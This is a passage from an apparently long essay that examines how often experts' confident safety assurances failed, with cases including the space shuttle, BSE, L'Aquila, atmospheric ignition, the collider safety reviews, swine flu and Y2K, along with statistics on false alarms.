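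The paper's claim that the virus was not deliberately manipulated had better support than its broader claim that a laboratory origin was implausible. Scientists can look for signs of deliberate design in a genome, but they cannot tell from it whether a researcher caught an unaltered natural virus while collecting or storing samples. To show that such an infection was implausible, the authors needed records from the Wuhan laboratories, which they did not have.

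Other experts were less certain at the time. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory completed an assessment on 27 May 2020, according to the *Document Index* (2026) of ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* reports that the assessment gave equal weight to a laboratory origin and a natural one. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reports that the assessment also found all the conditions for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus had been present at the Wuhan institute. Those conditions are only weak evidence that an accident happened.

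US intelligence agencies never agreed on the origin of COVID-19. In June 2023 four of them and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence. The Statesman reported in June 2026 that the agencies were still divided. Large parts of another set of intelligence records released in 2026 remain blacked out, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. The White House nevertheless presents a laboratory leak as the pandemic's "true origins", which is as hard to justify as the confidence of early 2020.

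In June 2025, WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens delivered its report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table", including a laboratory leak (WHO, 2025). In a later Nature article, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin (excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center, *COVID's origins*).

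The scientists who said in early 2020 that SARS-CoV-2 had a natural origin may turn out to be right, but they were more confident than their evidence allowed. By 2025, China still had not provided hundreds of early viral sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets or information about safety at its laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

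## How safe were the space shuttle, British beef and L'Aquila said to be?

The scientists who dismissed a laboratory origin for COVID-19 addressed the public themselves. More often, managers or officials relay what experts think, and they can change the message. NASA's managers gave a far lower estimate of the space shuttle's risk than most of its engineers did. British ministers repeated their scientists' conclusion about beef but gradually dropped the warning that came with it. An Italian official announced what scientists thought about the earthquake risk in L'Aquila before they had met to discuss it.

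### The managers' figure for the shuttle

NASA flew the space shuttle from 1981 to 2011. The shuttle completed 133 missions and lost two crews, according to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in 2003.

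The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the first fatal shuttle accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

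That figure was far from the failure rate of earlier solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's two boosters. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a mature design built with special care might fail slightly less often than 1 in 100 flights, but not as rarely as 1 in 1,000. NASA replied that those earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether NASA meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

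According to Jones, NASA needed a risk estimate because a shuttle was due to launch a probe carrying plutonium. The first study found that boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Johnson Space Center later used 1 in 100,000. The Air Force complained that the first study had collected failure data and then disregarded it.

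NASA had some reason to distrust such calculations. During the Apollo programme, one NASA assessment put the chance of success below 5 percent, and the agency's head stopped the work because he feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm". Six of the seven missions that tried to land on the Moon then succeeded. If each mission's chance had been 5 percent, the probability of six or more successes would have been about 1 in 10 million. Jones thinks that early fear of the risk made Apollo's engineers unusually careful, which may partly explain why the missions did better than the assessment predicted. But managers were wrong to respond to a bad calculation by no longer calculating the risk.

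### A safety factor of three

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's boosters. They were not designed to erode, but hot gas had eroded them on several flights before Challenger, in one case through a third of a ring's radius. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because an experiment had shown that a ring would fail only if cut a full radius deep.

Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The crack shows that the design has failed, and the next one may go deeper. NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice the predicted value and others were half. Just before the Challenger launch, engineers warned that the weather was much colder than on any earlier flight. Managers overruled them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later traced that decision to years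 of accepting damaged rings as normal.

Feynman also asked about the shuttle's main engines, which had worked properly on Challenger's last flight. They had had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, but only 3 in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is about 500 missions for one engine. Other people's estimates varied enormously.

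| Source of the estimate | Chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman, counting only unknown problems | At least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers did not all agree, and those who worked for the manufacturer were much more optimistic than the rest. Feynman found no such self-deception among the people who checked the shuttle's software. They had a separate team that looked for faults as a hostile customer would, and they treated every error it found as serious.

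The managers' assurance had failed by 1986. One loss in 25 flights is almost 800 times as likely if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 as it is if the risk is the managers' 1 in 100,000. Two losses in 135 flights are about 260,000 times as likely. Feynman did not know whether managers had exaggerated to protect NASA's funding or had sincerely believed their figure, so the case does not count as a lie. He thought the worst consequence of the figure was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was one of the seven people who died on Challenger.

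### Working out the real risk

Near the end of the programme, NASA estimated how dangerous the early shuttle flights had been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, started from the agency's latest probabilistic risk assessment, which included what engineers had learned from both accidents and 30 years of flights. The analysts then removed the later redesigns from the model to match the shuttle as it was in 1981, and added up the chances of all the accident sequences that would kill the crew. The total for the first flight was 8.3 percent, or about 1 in 12.

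This figure depends on the model. An earlier version of the model gave 1 in 9 for the first nine flights, according to a Florida Today article quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). The accident record cannot confirm either number, because 24 safe flights followed by a loss are only about 1.3 times as probable if the risk per flight was 1 in 12 as if it was 1 in 100.

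Hamlin found that the risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers. The risk then fell in steps, mostly after the accidents. NASA's managers had often argued that a risk was acceptable because the shuttle had flown with it before, but those successful flights had not made the shuttle any safer.

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett then estimated what a careful analyst could have known at the time. They greatly lowered the chances of booster failure and debris damage in Hamlin's model, as if neither accident had happened. Just before the Challenger flight, the real risk was about five times what this analyst would have found. If the real risk was still near 1 in 12, a thorough probabilistic risk assessment would have put it at about 1 in 60. That would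 have been a serious underestimate, but the managers' figure was about 8,000 times too low.

The shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, told Florida Today that there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. That is fair about the exact number, but Benjamin and his co-authors point out that engineers already knew, before each accident, that cold could make O-rings fail and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the shuttle. They underrated these dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well. Even after Challenger, a limited assessment in 1998 put the risk at 1 in 234. A change in how NASA applied the foam soon increased the total risk by about 80 percent, and foam later destroyed Columbia.

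Other new rockets have had the same problem. Benjamin and his co-authors compiled launches of 19 rocket systems between 1957 and 1999. Among those with at least five launches, 28 percent of the first five failed, compared with 7 percent of all launches. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, found 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of new or heavily modified rockets from experienced developers since 1980. They explain that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) usually describes a mature rocket, after early flights have exposed its design mistakes. In their worked example, the estimated risk of failure starts at 1 in 7 and falls to 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure.

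Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the total risk of a complex new system is typically about five times the known risk, because analysts have missed or underrated the rest. The total was barely higher than the known risk for the American Delta rocket, which engineers developed from an earlier model whose faults they had already found. It was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which were built in a great hurry. These multiples are rough, since they come from a handful of programmes, and most of the early rockets had no probabilistic risk assessment to compare with the results. They also apply only to estimates from a full assessment. Multiplying the shuttle managers' figure by five would still have given only 1 in 20,000.

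### How "remote" became "safe"

In 1988 the British government asked a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to assess BSE, or mad cow disease. In February 1989 the working party reported that the risk to people was "remote", partly because British sheep had carried a related disease, scrapie, for over 200 years with no evidence that people caught it. It added that if this assessment was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

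Ministers' statements to Parliament soon became more reassuring than that. On 16 February, before the report came out, Donald Thompson, a junior agriculture minister, said there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans", according to Hansard (1989), the official record of debates. The lack of evidence meant little, because vets had identified BSE only about two years earlier and related human diseases can take many years to appear.

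When the government summarised the report in Hansard for 28 February, it included the warning but changed "extremely serious" to "serious". In April an MP, Ron Davies, asked about the danger from cattle that were infected but not yet visibly ill. Thompson's whole answer, in Hansard, was that Southwood thought any implications for human health "most unlikely". The question mattered because the government was then removing only cattle with suspected BSE from the food supply.

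In June the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, went further than the working party and announced a ban on eating the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection. The precaution was sensible, but Hansard records that he presented it as a matter of "extreme prudence". The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) criticised the government for not telling those enforcing such measures about the possible risk to humans. Slaughterhouse workers who thought the rules were only for show had little reason to follow them carefully, and in 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses.

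The meat industry was even more reassuring. Driver (2000) reports in *BSE* that the inquiry criticised Colin Maclean, a former head of the Meat and Livestock Commission, for statements in 1990 suggesting that the precautions had been unnecessary. It also found exaggeration in the commission's 1995 advertising. Late that year the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said there was "no conceivable risk" from beef.

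On 20 March 1996 Dorrell had to tell Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new disease had killed 77 people by October 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*. The British total later reached 178, far below the worst forecasts of the 1990s, but nobody could have known that at the time of the assurances. Dorrell later said his remark had been a mistake, according to BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000).

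Lord Phillips, who led the BSE Inquiry, found that the government was preoccupied with preventing an "alarmist over-reaction" because it thought the risk remote. Many people could see that a risk existed, but "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", according to the inquiry's report, quoted in The Independent. Officials did not hide new research that cast doubt on the comparison with scrapie, such as the 1990 discovery of a similar disease in a domestic cat. But the inquiry found that they never told the public that the likelihood of human infection had changed.

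Southwood's working party also made a mistake in reasoning from scrapie to BSE. Two centuries of exposure to scrapie are good evidence that scrapie is harmless to people, but they are evidence about BSE only if the two diseases behave alike. The human cases do not prove that "remote" was an unreasonable estimate in 1989, since unlikely events sometimes happen. The working party also gave ministers a reason to act despite the low probability, by telling them how bad the consequences would be if it was wrong.

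### L'Aquila

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, for months when a magnitude 4.1 tremor struck on 30 March 2009. A local laboratory technician had added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from radon measurements. Italy's Civil Protection Department called its expert commission on major risks to a meeting in the city the next day. In a phone call that investigators recorded, the department's head described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public.

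The experts met for about an hour. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, who led the national geophysics institute, said that a large earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. Others said that a series of small tremors did not reliably signal a large one. The minutes are imperfect evidence because officials signed them only after the disaster.

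In a television interview recorded before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said the scientific community had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed with the reporter that people could relax with a glass of wine. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed more than 300 people.

His explanation was wrong. The energy of an earthquake grows by a factor of 10<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 32, with each step in magnitude, so the ratio between the two earthquakes was

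10<sup>1.5 × (6.3 − 4.1)</sup> = 10<sup>3.3</sup> ≈ 2,000

Smaller tremors could not have removed the danger, because the earthquake of 6 April released as much energy as about 2,000 tremors like the one on 30 March.

Boschi's statement was much easier to defend. Destructive earthquakes had hit L'Aquila in 1349, 1461 and 1703, or roughly one every 200 years, which gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 in an ordinary week. If the tremors had multiplied that chance by 100, it would still have been only 1 percent, so a scientist could correctly call a large earthquake in the following week unlikely. The city could not sensibly evacuate every time this happened, since 99 evacuations in 100 would be unnecessary. But a family in an old stone house might have chosen to sleep in the car for a few nights, and being told there was "no danger" took away their reason to do so.

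Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. Relatives testified that some victims usually went outside after strong tremors but had stayed in that night because of the official reassurance. Grief and hindsight may have affected this testimony, but it was specific, and tremors had shaken the city only hours before the earthquake. In October 2012 a judge sentenced all seven to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad protested that the court was punishing a failure to predict an earthquake, although the charge was that the experts had assessed the risk superficially and wrongly reassured people.

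In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the other six and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

### Who was wrong

For the shuttle, the managers were most at fault, because they had better estimates from their own engineers and from the record of earlier rockets. The best analysts would still have underestimated the risk, but by much less. With British beef, the analysts were wrong about the disease, and the people who presented their findings to the public made the error more dangerous by leaving out the warning. At L'Aquila, the man who spoke to the public was wrong. The scientists could have done more to correct him once the interview was broadcast, but "unlikely" was a reasonable description of the risk, even though the earthquake came six days later.

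## Which assurances were right?

Scientists have also dismissed disasters much worse than an earthquake, including the end of all life on Earth, and so far they have been right. An assurance can turn out to be right through luck rather than good reasoning, so the correct ones need as much checking as the wrong ones.

### Setting fire to the air

During the Second World War, physicists on the American atomic bomb project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they collide hard enough to react. If a bomb started reactions that produced heat faster than the hot air lost it, the fire would spread around the world. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out that nobody could test this safely, because a bad result would leave no survivors.

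The physicists therefore had to calculate the answer. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report known as LA-602. They finished it in 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded, but the project's scientists had satisfied themselves on the question before the first test. The argument compares two rates:

- **Heat gained.** Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists assumed, at worst, that they react every time they touch.
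- **Heat lost.** Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating more air.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the scientists' conclusion that energy losses "always overcompensate the gains", which meant the fire would go out.

The safety margin shrank as the assumed temperature rose, and at the highest temperatures the energy losses were less than three times the gains. But heating enough air to those temperatures would have taken the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, and the first bombs contained tens of kilograms at most. Radiation escaping through that much hot air would also have picked up extra energy from the electrons, cooling the air faster.

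Konopinski and his co-authors still mentioned a "distant probability" that air could burn in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work, but they gave no figure for the risk. The famous figure comes from Arthur Compton, who led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With 2.3 billion people then alive, a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

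Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1976 that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. In 2000 Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, asked him through a colleague about Compton's number. Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent agreed with Bethe on the physics, because nobody could have derived the number from the report. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so he probably did consider a risk of about that size acceptable.

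Bethe's claim has held through explosions hundreds of times as powerful as the first. But neither man gave the public an assurance before the first test, because the project was secret. The case is good evidence that physicists can sometimes rule out a catastrophe by calculation, but little evidence of how they speak to the public before a decision is made.

Physicists at the same laboratory made a serious mistake when they tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, according to *Probing the Improbable*. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had neglected the reactions of one, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

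Castle Bravo's designers had to predict the bomb's yield, and neglecting one reaction made their prediction wrong by a factor of two to four. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" only had to show that burning air would lose energy faster than fusion released it, and where knowledge was lacking, it used assumptions that made ignition look more likely. An error as large as Castle Bravo's could have eliminated its safety margin only at temperatures that no bomb could produce in enough air.

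### Strangelets and black holes

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. After newspapers and magazines asked whether it might destroy the Earth, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that the idea of RHIC making black holes was not credible, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that he also called a disaster involving strangelets "not plausible", but that his comments brought a surge of press inquiries.

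A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, particles that ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract nearby nuclei and turn them into strange matter until it had converted the whole planet. Theory suggested that collisions were unlikely to produce strangelets, and that any strangelet would be positively charged and so repel nuclei.

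Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to assess the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* relied mainly on theory but also used the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other and with planets and stars for billions of years. If *N* natural collisions have caused no disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is probably not much more than 1/*N*. The risk from *n* similar collisions in a machine is then at most about *n*/*N*.

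The argument is strongest against the fear that a collision could tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions had already happened close enough for us to have felt the effects. RHIC would make about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years, so the bound is

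(2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) / 10<sup>47</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup>

The danger from strangelets was harder to rule out. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 10<sup>28</sup> times without destroying it. But a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before doing any harm, whereas one made by two beams colliding head-on could be almost at rest. The bound on the risk therefore depends on how strangelets form and how well they survive.

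Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, based their bound on stars instead. Any dangerous strangelets that formed in space would eventually end up in new stars and blow them up, so astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. The table shows the bounds from both methods, with the average number of deaths if the risk equalled the bound and six billion people were alive.

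| Basis for the strangelet bound | Highest risk over ten years | Average deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 0.12 |
| Supernovae | 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 120 |
| Moon, stricter assumptions | 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious bound in the report | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 60,000 |
| Moon, if only collisions between very heavy nuclei count | No useful bound | Unknown |

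Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for loopholes as a devil's advocate. One, shown in the last row of the table, is that RHIC collides gold, and the Moon's surface contains too little gold or anything similar. The supernova bound also fails if strangelets last for more than about a millionth of a second but less than about a million years, because they would decay in space before reaching a star but could still destroy the Earth if a collider made them here. Kent did not think either possibility likely.

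He objected more strongly to how physicists had described the numbers. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven panel wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and his co-authors wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at the limit of their own bound the expected number of disasters over that time would be

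(5 × 10<sup>7</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) = 1

which means about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

A bound is a ceiling and not an estimate, and Kent accepted that the true risk was probably tiny or zero. But people who rely on the ceiling alone should be willing to accept a risk that high, and no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. For a stricter standard, he used a British rule for nuclear waste, which in effect rejects a yearly chance above one in a million of killing about five people. Scaled up to everyone on Earth, that becomes

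10<sup>−6</sup> × 5 / (6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−15</sup> a year

Counting future generations would lower it to about 10<sup>−22</sup>.

Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, had discussed comparing the risk with that of an asteroid large enough to wipe out humanity, roughly 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> a year. Kent replied that a natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. Others objected that such strict limits would halt much of human activity, and that he had ignored the benefits of research. He partly conceded the point about benefits. His limits are also hard to use, because hardly any scientific argument is reliable enough to support a figure like 10<sup>−15</sup>.

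Kent's complaint about who decided is more persuasive. The laboratories chose the physicists, who applied their own ideas of acceptable risk. The leader of CERN's panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, although this is a standard step in risk analysis. After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven panel withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the bounds and declined to say what risk was acceptable. By then the US government had approved RHIC, and Kent understood that it had relied partly on the original version. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original.

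The safety case for RHIC later turned out to have two more faults. Wilczek had ruled out black holes using assumptions that, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, later advances in string theory undermined. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this selection effect and still put the risk below 10<sup>−12</sup> a year. According to *Probing the Improbable*, RHIC had by then been running for five years on the flawed argument.

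CERN's larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), revived the fear of black holes because, in some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity could become strong at its energies. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth. The LHC's two main detectors would record a total of about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> collisions, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC experiments on Earth.

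"Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions" acknowledged that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC might move slowly enough to stay. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost at once, although nobody has yet observed the radiation involved. If some did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, with no visible harm. If they were both stable and neutral, very dense stars would have stopped them, and those stars still exist. The case does not fail if one of these arguments is wrong, which makes it stronger than the original argument for RHIC. But four of the five authors worked at CERN, so Kent's point about independence still applied.

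Both colliders have since run for years without disaster. This is weak evidence that the assurances were right, because even if the risk had been 1 in 100,000, the Earth would have had a 99.999 percent chance of surviving. Nobody would have been left to record a disaster, either. These assurances deserve credit mainly for their physics, and the panels' comments on acceptable risk deserve much less.

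### The pause on genetic engineering

Biologists handled a similar worry differently in the 1970s, when they had too little theory to calculate the risk. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into live *E. coli*, but other scientists persuaded him not to, in case the altered bacteria escaped.

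Berg then chaired a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which in 1974 asked biologists everywhere to suspend certain experiments. They complied, although many disagreed. In 1975 scientists, lawyers and officials met at Asilomar in California, with 12 journalists present, and agreed that most of the work could resume under strict rules, but not experiments with highly dangerous organisms. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding, then relaxed many of them over the following decades as the experiments proved mostly safe.

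In 2007 Berg said that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks" but had been sensible to be careful, because they had no data. According to AI Impacts, he added in 2015 that most of the committee had privately believed there was "little or no risk". So their private opinion was right, but they chose not to give the public that assurance.

The warning looks like a false alarm, since biologists later did much of the work it had warned about under looser rules, and no disaster followed. The evidence is weaker for the most dangerous organisms, because those stayed under strict rules. The pause delayed little research, since it lasted only until the conference and covered only some experiments.

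### Famine and swine flu

People who dismiss a warning are giving an assurance too, and sometimes they are right. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer people in that decade. Sceptics now cite failed forecasts like his against warnings about AI.

Critics of Ehrlich who expected farmers to keep up were right about the 1970s. His defenders can argue that new varieties of wheat and rice prevented the famine he predicted, but plant breeders had begun that work long before his book, and he had written that it was already too late to prevent a large rise in deaths. A more careful warning, that famine would follow if harvests stopped growing, would not have been proved wrong.

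Experts were more cautious about swine flu in 1976 but still raised a false alarm. That January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. New flu strains had caused major epidemics before, and in 1957 most of the vaccine had arrived too late. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, after a panel of experts unanimously backed the plan.

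Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe what happened next. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. It affected about 1 in 100,000 to 200,000 of the people vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million of the rest. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases and six deaths, and they suspended the programme. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. (The pandemic that began in 1977 involved a different virus.)

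Some researchers had doubted the danger. In Britain, scientists gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms, and the scientists concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. They were right, though six people are a small sample. An adviser to the American government had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus began to spread. Officials thought distribution would then take too long. Storing the vaccine would have avoided almost all of the harm, so the harmful mistake was to vaccinate before the virus had spread, not to take the warning seriously.

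### How common are false alarms?

Critics of regulation often say that false alarms are common. To check this claim, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 health and environmental cases that somebody had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected danger did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
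| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators took no action | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting against one risk could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Besides swine flu, the false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiating food, and extra corn planted in 1971 to guard against a crop disease, which returned but did much less damage than expected. Critics had also listed ozone depletion and the spread of BSE to people as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner classed ozone depletion as a real risk but BSE as unsettled, which is surprisingly cautious given that the British government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to people.

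Four of the 88 cases were false alarms. That share, less than 5 percent, is misleading because most of the other cases were not clearly real dangers. Among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner settled, one in eight was a false alarm. They also excluded false warnings that regulators had rightly ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. If all 11 warnings in that row were false, the share would rise to 15 out of 43, or 35 percent. That is too high, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

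Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles by people looking for false alarms, so finding only four false alarms counts strongly against those critics. But the critics would not have listed the many false alarms that people have forgotten. The review also covers only health and the environment, which leaves out the famines Ehrlich predicted, and few of its cases were potential catastrophes.

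Cox (2007) made a more serious objection to an earlier version of the review in *Regulatory False Positives*. He argued that the review's criteria could turn uncertain risks into "real" ones, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They also make at least one factual mistake, writing that Rasmussen's 1975 reactor study ignored human error when the study included it.

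Their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers goes further than their evidence. The missed dangers come mostly from companion volumes on early warnings, the first of which was limited to cases in which people failed to act. Comparing the two rates would require a list of warnings compiled before their outcomes were known.

### The year 2000 bug

The warnings about the year 2000 are hard to judge because people acted on them. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power grids and other services could fail, and governments and companies spent years and enormous sums on repairs. Very little went wrong when the date arrived. Sceptics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, while engineers credited the repairs.

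Italy and Russia prepared much less for the Y2K bug than the United States or Britain did, and they also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But Russia depended less on computers, and both countries could use software that companies elsewhere had already corrected. Programmers found and fixed many real faults. Nobody knows how much damage these would have done if everyone had ignored them, so an assurance that they would have done none is untested.

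## How often are experts' confident denials wrong?

Experts were wrong about the safety of British beef and the space shuttle, and right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Such cases can't show how often assurances fail, because people remember them for their outcomes or for how frightening the danger was. The answer also depends on which rate the question is about. Suppose experts give 1,000 assurances, each putting the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and 10 of them fail. Two more catastrophes happen that no expert had discussed, and someone writes a book about the 10 failures. Then 1% of all the assurances failed, experts had given assurances about 10 of the 12 catastrophes, and every assurance in the book failed.

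| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of the catastrophes had experts given assurances against? | 10 of 12, or 83% |
| What share of the assurances failed? | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
| What share of the experts' judgments were too confident? | Anything from about 1% to 100% |

The last answer is vague because outcomes alone cannot show how many of the assurances were too confident. If each of the 1,000 hazards had carried the claimed risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of failures would have been 0.1. There were 10, so the experts as a group were far too confident. Every hazard may really have carried a risk of about 1 in 100, in which case all 1,000 assurances were too confident, including the 990 that were never contradicted. Or 10 of the hazards may have been almost certain to end badly, while the rest were as safe as the experts claimed. The rate of overconfidence also covers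 warnings, since a forecast of disaster, such as Paul Ehrlich's of famine, can be too confident as well.

The book's 10 denials and 10 disasters don't show that experts who deny a danger are usually wrong, because the book would be the same whether experts had given 20 assurances or 20 million. It is evidence only of how often experts had denied the catastrophes that happened, and poor evidence even of that, because its author left out the two disasters nobody had denied.

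### Collections of famous mistakes

The best-known collection of experts' confident mistakes is *The Experts Speak* (1984) by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky. It includes the economist Irving Fisher's remark, shortly before the crash of 1929, that share prices had reached a permanently high plateau. Cerf and Navasky credited their research to a spoof "Institute of Expertology", so they were not claiming to measure how often experts are wrong. Readers make a mistake when they cite the book as evidence about experts in general.

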